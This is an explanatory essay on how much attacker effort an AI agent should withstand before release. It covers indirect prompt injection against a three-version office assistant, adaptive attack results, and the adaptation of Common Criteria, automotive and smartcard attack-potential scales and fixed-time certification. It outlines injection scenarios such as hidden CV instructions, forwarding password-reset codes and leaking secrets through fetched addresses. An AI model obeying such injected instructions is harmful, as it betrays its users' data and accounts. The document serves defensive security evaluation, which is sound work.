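# How much attacker effort an AI agent should withstand before deployment

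## What it means to require that an agent withstand an attacker

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools. It can search a mailbox, open a web page, send a message or run a program, and it chooses each step based on what it has read so far. Strangers write much of what it reads, which exposes it to indirect prompt injection. In this attack, someone hides instructions in an email, document or web page, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. Developers have made such attacks harder, but an attacker who puts in enough effort can often still succeed. Anyone who releases an agent therefore accepts that it will fail at some level of attacker effort, even if they never specify that level. The required effort is a level the developer sets in writing: the time, skill, computing and number of tries that the agent must withstand before release.

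In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C describes a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides text in a CV telling the model to approve it, and the model may follow that instruction, although the candidate never had access to the recruiter's system. Older software has a similar flaw called SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent it by sending commands and data to the database separately. A language model has no such separation, because it receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the CV as one run of text and predicts what comes next. Training a model to give less weight to instructions inside data helps, but David C expects some risk to remain, and adds that a system that cannot tolerate that risk may be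 a poor use for a language model.

In jailbreaking, unlike prompt injection, the user is the attacker and tries to get the model to break its own safety rules. Some of the most careful work on attacker effort is about jailbreaks, and its methods apply to agents better than its numerical results do.

### An office assistant in three versions

Consider an assistant that reads an employee's email, along with web pages that the employee picks out for it.

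- Version A only summarises what it reads.
- Version B can also send email from the employee's account.
- Version C can do everything B can, and can also pay invoices and run code on the employee's computer.

If all three agents use the same model and read the same mail, an attacker may find them about equally easy to fool, but would gain different things from each. David C's rule of thumb is to assume the worst that could happen if the attacker held the agent's tools directly. An attacker who hijacks A gets a false summary, which can still do damage if the employee acts on it. An attacker who hijacks B can have a password-reset code forwarded, or send a convincing fraudulent email to everyone the employee is meeting that day. Hijacking C also gives the attacker access to money and control of the machine.

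It matters that the employee, not the assistant, picks the web pages, because a version A that chose its own pages would already have a way to send data out. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a set of machine-checked definitions and proofs about agent designs, includes an injected email that instructs the agent to fetch an address with a secret attached, so that whoever runs the address can read the secret. A list of approved addresses stops that attack but still leaves a small leak. The injection can instruct the agent to fetch an approved page if the secret is 0 and a forbidden one otherwise, and an attacker who can see whether the system blocked the request learns whether the secret is 0.

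### Fixed lists and adaptive attackers

The obvious way to test any of these versions is to collect known injections, plant them in test emails and count how many work. This gives an attack success rate, the share of test scenarios in which the attack achieves its goal. According to *AutoPI* (2026), which presents an automated attacker, most published rates still come from fixed sets of this kind. *RAISED* (2026), on training agents to resist injection, defines a fixed (or static) attack as one whose text the attacker chooses independently of the defended model. A low rate on such attacks shows that the agent resists those particular texts. *AutoPI* calls this robustness to a "frozen distribution", which real attackers have no reason to stay inside.

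The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared existing attacks with new ones written for a specific model. Its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, describes tests on an agent running the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic released in October 2024, which was then among the best models at resisting hijacking. The strongest attack already in the test suite succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI staff and British government testers then developed new attacks using a random subset of the tasks in a simulated workplace, and tried them on tasks they had held back. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in three other simulated settings (travel, banking and a chat service) that the testers had not designed them for.

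That model is now old, and the fixed lists became outdated even sooner. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that such lists had stopped working on leading models by mid-2025. The paper's own attacker is a group of cooperating AI agents at Google DeepMind that revise their injections after seeing how the target responds. It still succeeded against every model it was tried on.

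*PIPETTE* (2026) distinguishes two ways an attacker can be adaptive. A defence-adaptive attacker knows how the protection works and designs the attack around it. An iterative-adaptive attacker tries something, looks at the result and tries again. An attacker can have one advantage without the other, as when a former employee of the firm that built the office assistant knows its filters in detail but might have only one chance to send an email. A stranger might know nothing about the filters but rent a copy of the same assistant and practise on it for a month. Each trial whose result the attacker can see counts as one query, whether it is run against the real agent or a copy.

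### The parts of a requirement

Cryptographers already have a template for stating how much attack a system should bear. In concrete security, as *A Quantitative Method for Evaluating Security Boundaries in Quantum Key Distribution* (2025) describes it, the designer presets the most resources an attacker may have, $t_{\max}$, and the highest success probability the designer will tolerate, $\epsilon_{\max}$. The system meets the requirement if

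$$\epsilon(\lambda, t_{\max}) \le \epsilon_{\max}$$

where $\epsilon$ is the attacker's probability of success and $\lambda$ is a security setting such as the length of a key.

An agent needs a longer version of the requirement because its attackers have different goals and use several resources that can't easily be converted into one another. The full version specifies the attacker's time, skill, queries, compute and goal, and the highest acceptable success rate. For version B, to use invented numbers, a developer might require that a professional security tester with two weeks, 1,000 queries to a copy of the assistant and $5,000 of computing can get the assistant to forward a password-reset code in at most 1% of test scenarios.

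Every part of that sentence can change the verdict. Queries are the easiest to demonstrate. CAISI took five attacker goals on which its attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average, repeated each attack 25 times, and saw the average rise to 80%. The attacks had not improved. A language model's output varies from run to run, and more tries give more chances of a bad one. Kurakin and colleagues build the count into their measure, the attack resistance rate at k, or ARR@k: the share of scenarios in which none of the first k adaptive attempts succeeds. Google's Gemini 4 Argon, the most robust model they tested, resisted in 87% of scenarios at 150 queries and in 66% when the attacker used its whole budget of up to 320. "Resists 87% of attacks" and "resists 66% of attacks" would both be honest descriptions of the same model facing the same attacker. (Google's protections outside the model were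 switched off for these runs, so neither figure describes a finished product.)

The requirement must fix the attacker's skill as well as the number of queries. In automated attacks, skill means the ability of the attacking model. With 150 queries, three weaker Gemini models failed against Gemini 4 Argon in every scenario, while a copy of Gemini 4 Argon succeeded in 13% of them. A developer who tested only with the weaker models would have recorded a perfect score.

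Compute matters because, as *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi et al., 2026) points out, one step of one attack can take orders of magnitude more computation than one step of another. "Within ten queries" may therefore mean a trivial amount of computation or a considerable one. Time matters too, because a person with six months and 1,000 queries can study the agent between tries in a way that a person with one afternoon cannot. The stage of the attack that the time covers also makes a difference, since designing an attack and launching it can take very different amounts of effort (Schneider, 2007). If two weeks of work yields an email that hijacks one copy of the assistant, sending the same email to a thousand other copies may take minutes.

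Test results also depend on the attacker's goal. CAISI's five goals ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing the user's largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. Success rates differed widely among them, and the 57% average shows neither that variation nor the much larger variation in harm. Running a malicious program, for example, succeeded often and is especially harmful because it makes further attacks possible. The choice of goal also affects what a test measures. Kurakin and colleagues deliberately had their attacker aim for tool calls that were unrelated to the user's task and mostly harmless, because a model may refuse an obviously criminal action even when an injection has otherwise worked. Their figures are good evidence on whether the model ignores strangers' instructions, but weaker evidence on whether version C would pay a fraudulent invoice.

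"Withstand" has no fixed meaning unless the requirement includes a rate of attack success. A strict reader would fail an agent if attacks succeeded in one scenario in a thousand, while a lenient one might pass it at one in three. The rate also needs a defined denominator, such as scenarios or individual emails. ARR@k is the share of scenarios in which the search found no working injection in its first k attempts. It does not give the chance that a particular malicious email works, and a developer who confuses the two will overestimate or underestimate the danger.

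Most requirements also include an assumption about what the attacker knows and can see. *PIPETTE* assumes that the attacker knows the agent's architecture and its defence, which is the cautious choice because details of a widely sold product rarely stay secret. What the attacker can see can change the result by itself. When Kurakin and colleagues let an attacker read the target's private reasoning, the resistance of Gemini 3.8 Flash at 150 queries fell from 73% to 61%.

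### Required effort and testing budget

How hard the developer should test is a separate question. The testing budget is the effort that testers spend attacking the agent before release, and it depends on the launch date and the cost of experts and computing. The required effort should depend on who might attack and what they could gain. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, the advice on protections against misuse from Britain's AI Security Institute, recommends stating the requirement first, preferably with the threat actors and assumptions spelled out, and gathering evidence later. The order matters because, as Schneider explains, a designer who builds the defences before describing the threats risks defending against the wrong adversary.

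When developers don't first decide how much attacker effort an agent must withstand, the testing budget becomes the requirement by default. If the agent survives a week of testing, they ship it as safe enough, although nobody decided that a week was the right amount.

The effort spent testing an agent need not equal the attacker effort it is required to withstand. A tester with the source code and full logs may do in a day what takes an outsider a month, so a modest amount of testing can sometimes support a larger requirement. I think testing more often supports a requirement smaller than the effort spent, because a test that finds nothing supports only a limited conclusion.

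*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates in dollars what it costs to find a jailbreak that works across most requests in a dangerous field such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. It estimates that finding one by random search over known techniques costs about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers found no such jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so they give only a lower bound on the cost for those models. An attacker using the same method would probably have to spend at least that much, and might not find a jailbreak however much they spent.

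The words "the same method" matter because the results depend heavily on how attacks are chosen. On Grok 4.5, 1,000 random combinations of techniques produced 63 of these jailbreaks, while 500 that experts had chosen produced 385. Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adjust to the target's responses, so their lower bound does not cover a patient adaptive attacker, who might succeed with less effort. They call how robust a model ought to be "a complex question" and instead set a minimum standard based on defences that several companies already use.

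### Whether to name a finite attacker at all

Some researchers would object to requiring that an agent withstand a set amount of attacker effort. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Attacker Moves Second* that a defence should be measured against the strongest possible attacker, one who knows the design and whose computing budget is not artificially restricted. Machine learning researchers have repeatedly published defences that looked strong against weak attacks and then failed against variants of known ones. Nasr and colleagues themselves got past twelve defences, most of which had reported near-zero attack success. The people who set the attack budget are often the ones who built the defence, and a small budget makes the defence look stronger than it is.

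Nasr and colleagues say they are studying only whether a defence works, not how hard it is to break. Their attacker still has limits, because they accept defences that, like encryption, would take more computing power to break than current technology can deliver. They do not accept that needing a cluster of graphics processors for 24 hours is a barrier of that kind. An agent has no equivalent of $\lambda$, because it has no key that a developer can lengthen to put an attack out of everyone's reach.

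Ehghaghi and colleagues start from the work factor, the older idea that a defender should compare the cost of breaking a system with the resources of likely attackers. A four-letter password has 456,976 possibilities, which would slow down someone typing guesses by hand, but a machine that tries a million a second would get through them in under half a second. On this view, real attackers have finite budgets and choose targets by expected return, so a defender does not need perfect robustness as long as attacks cost enough that realistic attackers give up.

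Smith (2012), reviewing a well-known list of security principles from 1975, recounts that the list's compilers doubted whether the work factor suited computers, because intruders often got in by finding a flaw rather than by systematic guessing. Most practitioners have since embraced the work factor, though Smith warns that the efforts needed to exploit different kinds of weakness often can't be compared. Prompt injection can involve either guessing or finding a flaw. An automated search through thousands of candidate texts resembles guessing a password, and its effort can be measured by counting queries. But a person who thinks of a new kind of deception on the first morning has found a flaw, and a count of queries would not have predicted that.

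The case for finite budgets has a gap, because a work factor is the cost of the cheapest attack, while an experiment measures only the cost of the attacks that someone ran. If an attack succeeds for $100, breaking the agent costs at most $100, and a cleverer attacker may manage it for $5. Ehghaghi and colleagues, for example, ran three existing jailbreak methods, with at most ten queries each, on open models of up to 8 billion parameters, and they acknowledge that they did not tailor attacks to particular defences. Deterrence also fails if one success pays many times over. Spending $5,000 to find an attack is a poor investment if the target is one employee's mailbox, but it becomes an excellent one if the same attack works on a hundred thousand mailboxes.

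Still, the two positions conflict less than they seem to. Nasr and colleagues ask whether a defence deserves to be called robust, which is the right question for anyone who publishes or buys one. A developer deciding on release, however, has to choose among versions. If versions A, B and C share a model that somebody can fool, they all get the same verdict against an unrestricted attacker, which doesn't help the developer choose. Ehghaghi and colleagues describe their work as complementary to that of Nasr and colleagues. Nasr and colleagues grant that detectors they defeated are still useful against unsophisticated attackers, which makes sense only if the attacker's effort matters.

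A finite requirement can also keep most of what Nasr and colleagues want if it limits the attacker's resources but not the attacker's methods. It can legitimately cap the attacker at 1,000 queries, but it should not allow only injections from last year's list, because that assumes the attacker won't try anything new. Testers should then use the strongest adaptive attacks they can fit within the resource limit.

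For some actions, the unrestricted question also has a favourable answer. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* describes an agent that may send one email per run. If the agent sends the user's calendar before it reads a stranger's message, it has already used its one email, and the system refuses every injected request to send another, however the attacker words it. If the agent reads the message first, the limit fails, because the injection can use the one permitted email to send out a reset code. Ordinary program logic outside the model enforces the limit, so the protection doesn't depend on the attacker's budget. Version B could work this way for some tasks, though not for answering a message it has just read. For version C, where a single fraudulent payment might justify months of preparation, a developer may find that the agent must withstand more effort than testers could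 realistically simulate. The developer would then have to choose between restricting payments in a similar way and leaving them out.

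## How product certification rates the effort an attack takes

Makers of firewalls, operating systems and smartcards already state how strong an attacker their products withstand, many of them under the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products. The developer names the security functions and the attacker they should resist, an independent laboratory attacks the product, and a certification body confirms the verdict. The 2022 edition of the standard's evaluation methodology rates an attack by its attack potential, a points total that rises with the effort the attack takes. A product can pass even if the laboratory breaks it, as long as every successful attack scored enough points.

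### Five factors

An evaluator scores an attack on five factors and adds up the points. The total covers the effort of noticing a possible weakness, working out how to exploit it and carrying out the attack on the product.

| Factor | Grades and points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 0 for up to a day, 1 for a week, 2 for two weeks, 4 for a month, 7 for two months, 10 for three, 13 for four, 15 for five, 17 for six, 19 for anything longer |
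| Expertise | layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, multiple experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | unnecessary or unlimited access 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, multiple bespoke 9 |

A proficient person knows how products of this type behave, and an expert also knows the underlying algorithms and attack techniques. Ten experts in the same subject still count as one, because the 8 points for multiple experts apply only when separate steps of the attack need expertise in quite different fields, such as cryptography and hardware tampering.

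Knowledge means information about this particular product. Anything on the internet is public, and a document that the developer shares under a non-disclosure agreement is restricted. The top two grades cover information known only to certain teams inside the company and information known only to a few individuals there.

Window of opportunity, the least intuitive of the five factors, depends on how long the attacker needs access, whether the defender might notice, and how many specimens of the product the attacker uses up. Access is easy if the attack needs less than a day and fewer than ten specimens, moderate if it needs less than a month and fewer than a hundred, and difficult otherwise. Some attacks need more access than anyone can get, such as two weeks of work on a key that changes every week. Evaluators treat those as impossible and don't score them.

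Equipment is standard if an attacker can easily buy or download it. Specialised equipment includes hundreds of PCs linked over the internet and more extensive attack scripts. Bespoke equipment is custom-made, restricted in distribution or very expensive.

Attackers can often trade one factor for another. IPA, Japan's IT promotion agency, gives the example of a password that a layman could find by entering guesses over a long time, or a proficient person could find quickly with many PCs. If the layman needs two months, that route scores 7. If the proficient person finishes within a day on hundreds of PCs, that route also scores 7, with 3 points for expertise and 4 for equipment. Most pairs of routes won't have equal scores, so the evaluator has to score each route, and the verdict depends on the lowest-scoring one that works.

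The methodology assigns no points for motivation, although it lists motivation with expertise and resources as part of attack potential. Motivation can mean how likely an attack is, how valuable the asset is, or how much skill and money the attacker will commit. Likelihood is hard to infer from motivation except at the extremes, and value depends on who judges it. Motivation therefore matters mostly before scoring, when the developer decides which attackers to plan for. Fraudsters' interest in an assistant that can pay invoices is a reason to demand a higher grade of version C, but it doesn't make any particular injection harder to find.

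The points are a matter of judgement. The methodology describes them as "not mathematically proven" and gives no derivation, and evaluators may need to adjust them to the technology and its surroundings. The table also sets how much each kind of effort counts relative to the others. For instance, the step from layman to expert is worth 6 points, a little less than two months of work. That weighting may suit one kind of product and be badly wrong for another. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026) cites earlier work on machine-learning models in automated driving, in which Schröder and Breier concluded that no single value can express an attacker's effort.

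The total also leaves out luck, because the table has no row for it, though an evaluator may argue for a different rating if an attack relies on an unlikely chance event. Luck matters more for a language model than for most software, since the same injection may work on one run and fail on the next.

### From points to a verdict

The standard has five levels of vulnerability analysis, AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5 (VAN.1 to VAN.5). VAN.1 and VAN.2 both require resistance to an attacker with Basic attack potential and differ in how deeply the evaluator looks for weaknesses. VAN.3 requires resistance to Enhanced-Basic attackers, VAN.4 to Moderate and VAN.5 to High. If an attack succeeds, its total determines which levels the product can still meet.

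| Points of the working attack | Attack potential it needs | Levels the product can still meet |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | none |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | VAN.1 and VAN.2 |
| 14–19 | Moderate | VAN.1 to VAN.3 |
| 20–24 | High | VAN.1 to VAN.4 |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | all five |

The grade describes the attacker needed to break the product, so a lower grade means a weaker product. A product that a Basic attacker can break fails every level. In the methodology's example, a product with a VAN.5 claim is broken by an attack rated at 21 points. That attack is within reach of a High attacker, and VAN.5 requires resistance to High attackers, so the product fails, though this attack would not have ruled out a VAN.4 claim.

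A residual vulnerability is a weakness that everyone involved knows about but that stays in a certified product because the evaluator has judged that exploiting it takes more than the assumed attacker has. Even a VAN.5 product may have some, as long as exploiting them takes an attacker beyond High. In *Cyber Security (CYBER); Methods and Protocols for Security; Part 3* (2025), the European standards body ETSI expects a penetration test without limits to break or bypass at least one security function, so it uses the VAN levels to set the limits. Certified products are therefore tested against an attacker with limited means, and a developer of agents has to decide whether to do the same.

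With agents, as with firewalls, evaluators can dismiss a weakness as infeasible to exploit if something in the product's surroundings blocks it, such as a bank's rule that a person must approve each of version C's payments. Weaknesses that look hard to exploit one at a time may also be easier to exploit together. For example, an injection that can only get the assistant to open a web page seems minor, but that page may contain a stronger injection.

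### The versions for cars and smartcards

The car industry's cybersecurity standard, ISO/SAE 21434, includes an example scale derived from the Common Criteria one. Carmakers use it to rate how feasible an attack is, so a higher score gets a lower rating, the reverse of the Common Criteria: 0 to 13 points means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. The points are the same in both tables, except that the ISO/SAE time scale leaves out the steps worth 7, 10, 13 and 15. It goes from 4 points for an attack that takes up to a month to 17 for one that takes up to six months.

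An attack scores 10 points on both the Common Criteria and automotive scales if an expert needs a month to find an injection using public information, ordinary equipment and a private copy of the assistant. If the search takes five weeks, the Common Criteria total rises to 13 and the grade stays at Enhanced-Basic. The automotive total rises to 23, and the attack's feasibility drops from high to low, skipping medium. No one could estimate the length of such a search accurately enough to justify so large a difference.

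Breier and Hou show how much such ratings can vary for a single attack, an electromagnetic pulse that disrupts the check a car's computer makes on its software at start-up or during an update. The first person to develop the attack needs months, so it scores 27, or very low feasibility. For someone who follows the published procedure on their own unit, it scores 11, or high feasibility. It scores 15 if that person has a workshop's access to the car, and 21 if they are a stranger who has to remove and refit the unit unnoticed. The same attack on the same device therefore receives all four feasibility ratings across these cases. Breier and Hou also report criticism from within the industry that analysts understand the window of opportunity very differently and that the results are inconsistent.

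Smartcard evaluators score an attack twice to separate the first attacker's effort from that of later attackers. Under ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), a draft for the European Union's certification scheme, the identification score covers creating the attack and showing that it works. The exploitation score covers repeating it on another card, and evaluators assume that a different person does this using the first attacker's step-by-step instructions. Evaluators add the two scores, so the grade boundaries are set higher, and a card needs at least 16 points to count as resistant to even a Basic attacker.

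### Two injections against the office assistant

In this example, an attacker wants version B, which can also send email, to forward a password-reset code. The company bought the assistant from a vendor who will rent the same product to anyone.

A proficient person rents a copy of the assistant, reads the public documentation and finds a working injection within a week on an ordinary laptop. The attack scores 1 for time, 3 for expertise, and 0 for knowledge, access and equipment. Its total of 4 falls in the Basic grade, and the assistant fails every level.

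Suppose the vendor then improves the assistant so that finding an injection takes experts two months. If they are all experts in attacking language models, they count as one expert, and the attack scores 7 for time plus 6 for expertise, or 13. The assistant passes VAN.2 but fails VAN.3. If one step required expertise in a different field, such as the cryptography that authenticates email, the expertise score would rise to 8 and the total to 15, and the assistant would also pass VAN.3.

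The other two scales rate the same attacks differently. In the smartcard column below, a layman repeats the attack by sending a prepared email from an ordinary computer in under an hour, which adds only 2 points.

| Injection | Common Criteria | Automotive | Smartcard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proficient person, one week | 4, fails every level | 4, high feasibility | 7, no rating |
| Experts in one field, two months | 13, passes VAN.2 | 23, low feasibility | 13, no rating |
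| Experts in two fields, two months | 15, passes VAN.3 | 25, very low feasibility | 15, no rating |

Two months of expert work looks like a serious barrier on the automotive scale, but it doesn't even show resistance to a Basic attacker on the smartcard scale, largely because anyone can reuse the result at once. Nobody designed either scale for agents, so neither rating is authoritative. Still, an email that someone has already written is more like a published smartcard script than a car part that each thief has to unbolt.

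These scores depend heavily on the attacker being able to practise on a rented copy. If the company had built the assistant for itself, outsiders could test injections only by emailing its employees, and someone might notice. A week of such probing would count as moderate access, which adds 4 points, and the one-week injection would score 8, which is still Basic. Two months of probing would count as difficult access, which adds 10 points. The two-month injection by experts in one field would then rise from 13 to 23, and the assistant would pass VAN.4 with the same model and defences.

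### Whether text attacks crowd into the lowest grades

An attack that uses a rented copy, public documentation and a laptop scores zero on three of the five factors, so only time and expertise can raise its score. If the attacker is an expert, the attack must take more than two weeks to rate above Basic, more than two months to reach Moderate, more than four to reach High and more than six to reach Beyond High. If the attacker is a proficient person working alone, the attack can't score above 22, however long the search takes. Text attacks can therefore reach the upper grades, but almost entirely by taking longer.

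Real attacks seem unlikely to use that much time. Kurakin and colleagues' automated attacker used at most 320 queries per scenario. Building it took expertise, but someone who already had such a system could probably run those queries in days. IPA's two worked examples, which concern ordinary software, show how much a ready-made tool reduces the rated effort. An attack scores 12 points, including 4 for specialised equipment, if an expert spends up to two weeks modifying a tool from the internet. It scores 3 if the published tool works as it stands and a proficient person can use it within a day.

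Ratings on other scales cluster in a similar way. Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, applied four general-purpose methods of rating software vulnerabilities to 56 attacks on language models, including jailbreaks and prompt injections, and found that scores varied very little between types of attack. This is only indirect evidence, because those methods mix effort with harm or urgency, and three language models supplied assessments for the study.

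*Analysis of attacks on AI systems* (2026), by the French industry groups Campus Cyber and Hub France IA, comes closer to attack potential. It rates the ease of an attack from 1 to 3 (easiest) on time, resources, expertise, knowledge and access, then rounds the average. Its example of corrupting a public chatbot through the data it retrains on gets 3 on every factor. Averaging makes the crowding of scores worse, because an attack that needed an expert but was otherwise as easy as possible would average 2.6, which rounds to 3, the same score as an attack anyone could carry out.

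Text attacks probably cluster near the bottom of the scale, and that is partly accurate. If a proficient person with a laptop can break an assistant in a week, "Basic" is a fair description, and a finer scale wouldn't make the assistant any safer. But the Basic grade covers everything from a layman who pastes in a published injection (0 points) to an expert who needs two weeks of original work (8 points). A developer who doubled the time an expert needs to find an attack, from one week to two, would have made real progress, but the grade wouldn't change.

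### Where queries and compute would fit

The table has no row for queries. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) describes the complexity of a prompt injection by the number of prompts, the number of conversational turns, the execution time and the difficulty of crafting the text. Time and difficulty correspond roughly to the table's elapsed time and expertise, but the table gives no points for prompts or turns in themselves. Kurakin and colleagues found that a larger query budget alone let their attacker succeed in more scenarios. Yet an attacker with a rented copy would score 0 for access, however many queries the search took.

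A worked example in the Common Criteria methodology suggests one solution, which is to convert queries into time. Users of a terminal choose a code of at least four digits, with no repeated digits and no runs such as 7654, which leaves 5,026 four-digit codes. A lock-out rule limits an attacker to 60 guesses an hour. Finding the right code takes 2,513 guesses on average, or about 42 hours, so the guesses count in the score as days of work. The example's total is 1 point, although the methodology's own table seems to give 2, because easy access also earns a point.

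For an agent, this conversion works only if the provider limits the query rate and attackers can't bypass the limit. If each account is limited to ten queries an hour, an attacker needs about four days to send 1,000 queries from one account, but only an hour with a hundred accounts.

Queries against the real target fit better under window of opportunity, because each one is an email that someone may notice. The smartcard scale replaces that factor with the number of cards, partly because some attacks succeed on only a fraction of the cards an attacker tries. An injection that works on one assistant in fifty is the same kind of attack, but sending fifty emails costs almost nothing compared with buying fifty cards. A scale for agents would therefore have to base the points on the attacker's chance of getting caught or blocked.

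Compute counts as equipment, for which the smartcard document has a clearer rule than the general methodology. It classes equipment that costs up to €10,000 as standard, up to €200,000 as specialised and above that as bespoke. A high-end graphics card is standard. These are purchase prices, which the document distinguishes from the cost of an attack. Someone attacking an agent will usually rent compute and pay for each run. The sums of under $300 that Timm and colleagues estimated for finding jailbreaks in two models would score 0 for equipment, and the $5,000 of compute in the invented requirement for version B most likely would too.

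An attacking model is harder to rate, since it is equipment that also supplies expertise and saves time. The methodology describes a milder version of this problem. Skill and equipment usually go together, except when somebody distributes a tool that takes little skill to use. Tests by Kurakin and colleagues showed that a stronger attacking model can succeed where weaker ones always fail. If anyone can rent the stronger model, an attack that a layman completes with it in a day scores 0. If its developer keeps it private, the model arguably counts as bespoke equipment, which adds 7 points. The attack's score could then drop by 7 on the day the developer releases the model.

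### What a scale for agents would change

The smartcard industry has shown that a rating scale can be adapted to one kind of product, and several of its changes would suit agents. The most useful change is to score discovering an attack separately from repeating it. An agent scale should probably not add the two scores together, because the total would obscure the difference between an injection that took two months to find but works everywhere and one that the attacker has to rework for every mailbox. In the extreme case where the first attacker extracts a master key shared by all the cards, the smartcard document gives no points for repeating the attack.

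The smartcard scale also has a sixth factor, for "open samples", which are cards that let the evaluator run test software or bypass some countermeasures. They speed up testing, but an ordinary attacker might never get one. The evaluator therefore scores the attack twice. The first score is for the attack with the open sample, and adds 2 to 9 points depending on how closely the developer guards such samples. The second is for the attack as someone without a sample would have to carry it out. The lower total normally counts, but the evaluator discards the first score if the attack is impractical without the sample and certain other conditions hold.

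Testers of agents often have similar advantages. They may have a copy with its filters off, or be able to read the model's private reasoning, which helped the attacker in one of the tests by Kurakin and colleagues. Without a rule like the one for open samples, it is unclear whether such a result understates the agent's resistance to outsiders.

Queries and compute would each need a row, perhaps with a new grade at every factor of ten. Time would need finer steps at the short end, where the smartcard scale already separates an hour from a day. Each score would also need a success rate and a fixed goal, as the requirement does. *RMF* (2024), a framework for measuring risk to machine-learning models, sets the goal as a predefined amount of damage and centers on how little effort an attacker needs to cause it.

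The top grades would be the hardest to apply to AI agents. To show that an attack on a smartcard takes six months, laboratories extrapolate instead of attacking it for that long. The smartcard document allows its longest time grade, more than four months, only when well-understood measurements show how the required time grows, not on the basis of intuition or chance success. For a cryptographic key, an evaluator can recover part of the secret and calculate how long the rest would take. A half-finished search for an injection gives no comparable measurement, because the next attempt may succeed immediately. A developer could define a grade for agents that withstand an expert for six months, but would struggle to prove that any agent met it.

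Recalibration could also be used just to give agents better ratings. If most agents fail every VAN level, their vendors will have an interest in a scale on which some of them reach Moderate. New boundaries would be legitimate if they separated attacks that differ in effort, but they would mislead buyers who assumed that "Moderate" meant the same for an agent as for a firewall.

A developer can avoid much of this by not adding up the points. The Common Criteria methodology allows a developer to specify attackers' level on each factor instead of an overall grade. Breier and Hou compare attacks in a similar way, without exchange rates. One attack makes another irrelevant if it needs no more of any factor and can cause at least as much damage. Suppose one injection takes an expert a week and another takes an expert a month, and both forward the reset code using the same access, information and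 equipment. The developer can set aside the month-long injection until the other is fixed. If the week-long injection needs secret information and the month-long one doesn't, neither makes the other irrelevant, and the developer has to deal with both.

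## Tests with a fixed budget of expert time

Security evaluation schemes lighter than the Common Criteria use time-boxed tests, whose length or workload is fixed in advance. These schemes may allow only 15 days, while vulnerability analysis and testing under the Common Criteria can take up to several months of effort, according to TU Graz's lecture slides *Security Evaluation and Certification* (2024). A developer who hires outside experts to attack an agent for the two weeks before launch is also running a time-boxed test, usually with fewer rules.

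### Who sets the number of days

France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, began a trial of the first such scheme, the CSPN (first-level security certification), in 2008. Its German counterpart, BSI, followed in 2021 with the BSZ (accelerated security certification), and in 2022 the agencies agreed to recognise each other's certificates. In both schemes, an independent laboratory tests the product, as under the Common Criteria, and the agency certifies it.

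ANSSI and BSI's *Strengthening Cybersecurity with Fixed Time Cybersecurity Certification of IT-Products* explains that the laboratory and the agency agree on a budget of 15 to 60 person-days before the evaluation starts. The French rules, in ANSSI's *Certification de sécurité de premier niveau des produits des technologies de l'information* (2023), set a default of 25 person-days within eight weeks, plus 10 person-days if essential security functions rely on cryptography. The rules let the agency ask for a different figure and let the laboratory propose one with a justification, but they don't give the vendor either option.

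The two agencies say the budget is consistent with the strength of the expected attacker, but they also tie it to the product's complexity and range of features. In the French scheme, complexity seems to matter more. ANSSI's examples of what can justify changing the budget are a laborious installation, many security functions, proprietary protocols, a repeat evaluation, and access to source code. They don't include a stronger attacker, and the default pass mark is the same for 15 days as for 60.

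That would be a poor way to budget for the office assistant. The only difference between versions A and B is that B can send email, so B might get a few extra days of expert time at most, even though a hijacked B can do much more damage than a hijacked A.

The European standard for such schemes is EN 17640, CEN's *Fixed-time cybersecurity evaluation methodology for ICT products* (2022). Under this standard, the body that designs a scheme first assesses the risks in its field and assigns an attacker strength to each level of assurance. It then chooses the evaluation tasks, sets their parameters, such as the number of days, and adds tasks if the first choice looks too weak for that attacker. The Estonian edition, EVS's *Fixed-time cybersecurity evaluation methodology for ICT products* (2026), includes a later amendment and has been valid since 15 July 2026. It still covers all three European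 assurance levels (basic, substantial and high).

The 2022 text also warns that a fixed-time scheme probably can't deal with attackers of Moderate or High attack potential, because testers would need detailed documentation to match them. The CSPN follows the standard's requirements for "high" assurance but tests resistance only up to an Enhanced-Basic attacker, two grades below High, so the two uses of "high" are easy to confuse.

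### A frozen product and a choice of targets

Once a CSPN evaluation begins, the laboratory works in what ANSSI calls tunnel mode. The vendor may not contact the testers unless they ask, sees no findings until the agency has approved them, and may not update the product. ANSSI says these rules follow from the fixed budget. If the vendor could patch each flaw as it was found, the testers would spend their limited time retesting patches, and their report would cover several versions of the product.

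Freezing the product also keeps the vendor from tuning it against the specific attacks the testers try. For an agent, this would mean freezing the model, the developer's instructions, the filters, the tools and the permissions. A developer who rents the model from another company would need a version that the provider agrees not to change during the test.

The testers can't try everything in 25 days. ANSSI's *Critères pour l'évaluation en vue d'une certification de sécurité de premier niveau* (2024) requires them to choose a strategy that lets them form an opinion on the whole attack surface in that time, and to justify their priorities. They draw on known vulnerabilities, the documentation and their own search for new flaws, and they check the easiest attacks before trying harder ones. If there are too many known vulnerabilities to analyse in time, they may fail the product for that reason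 alone.

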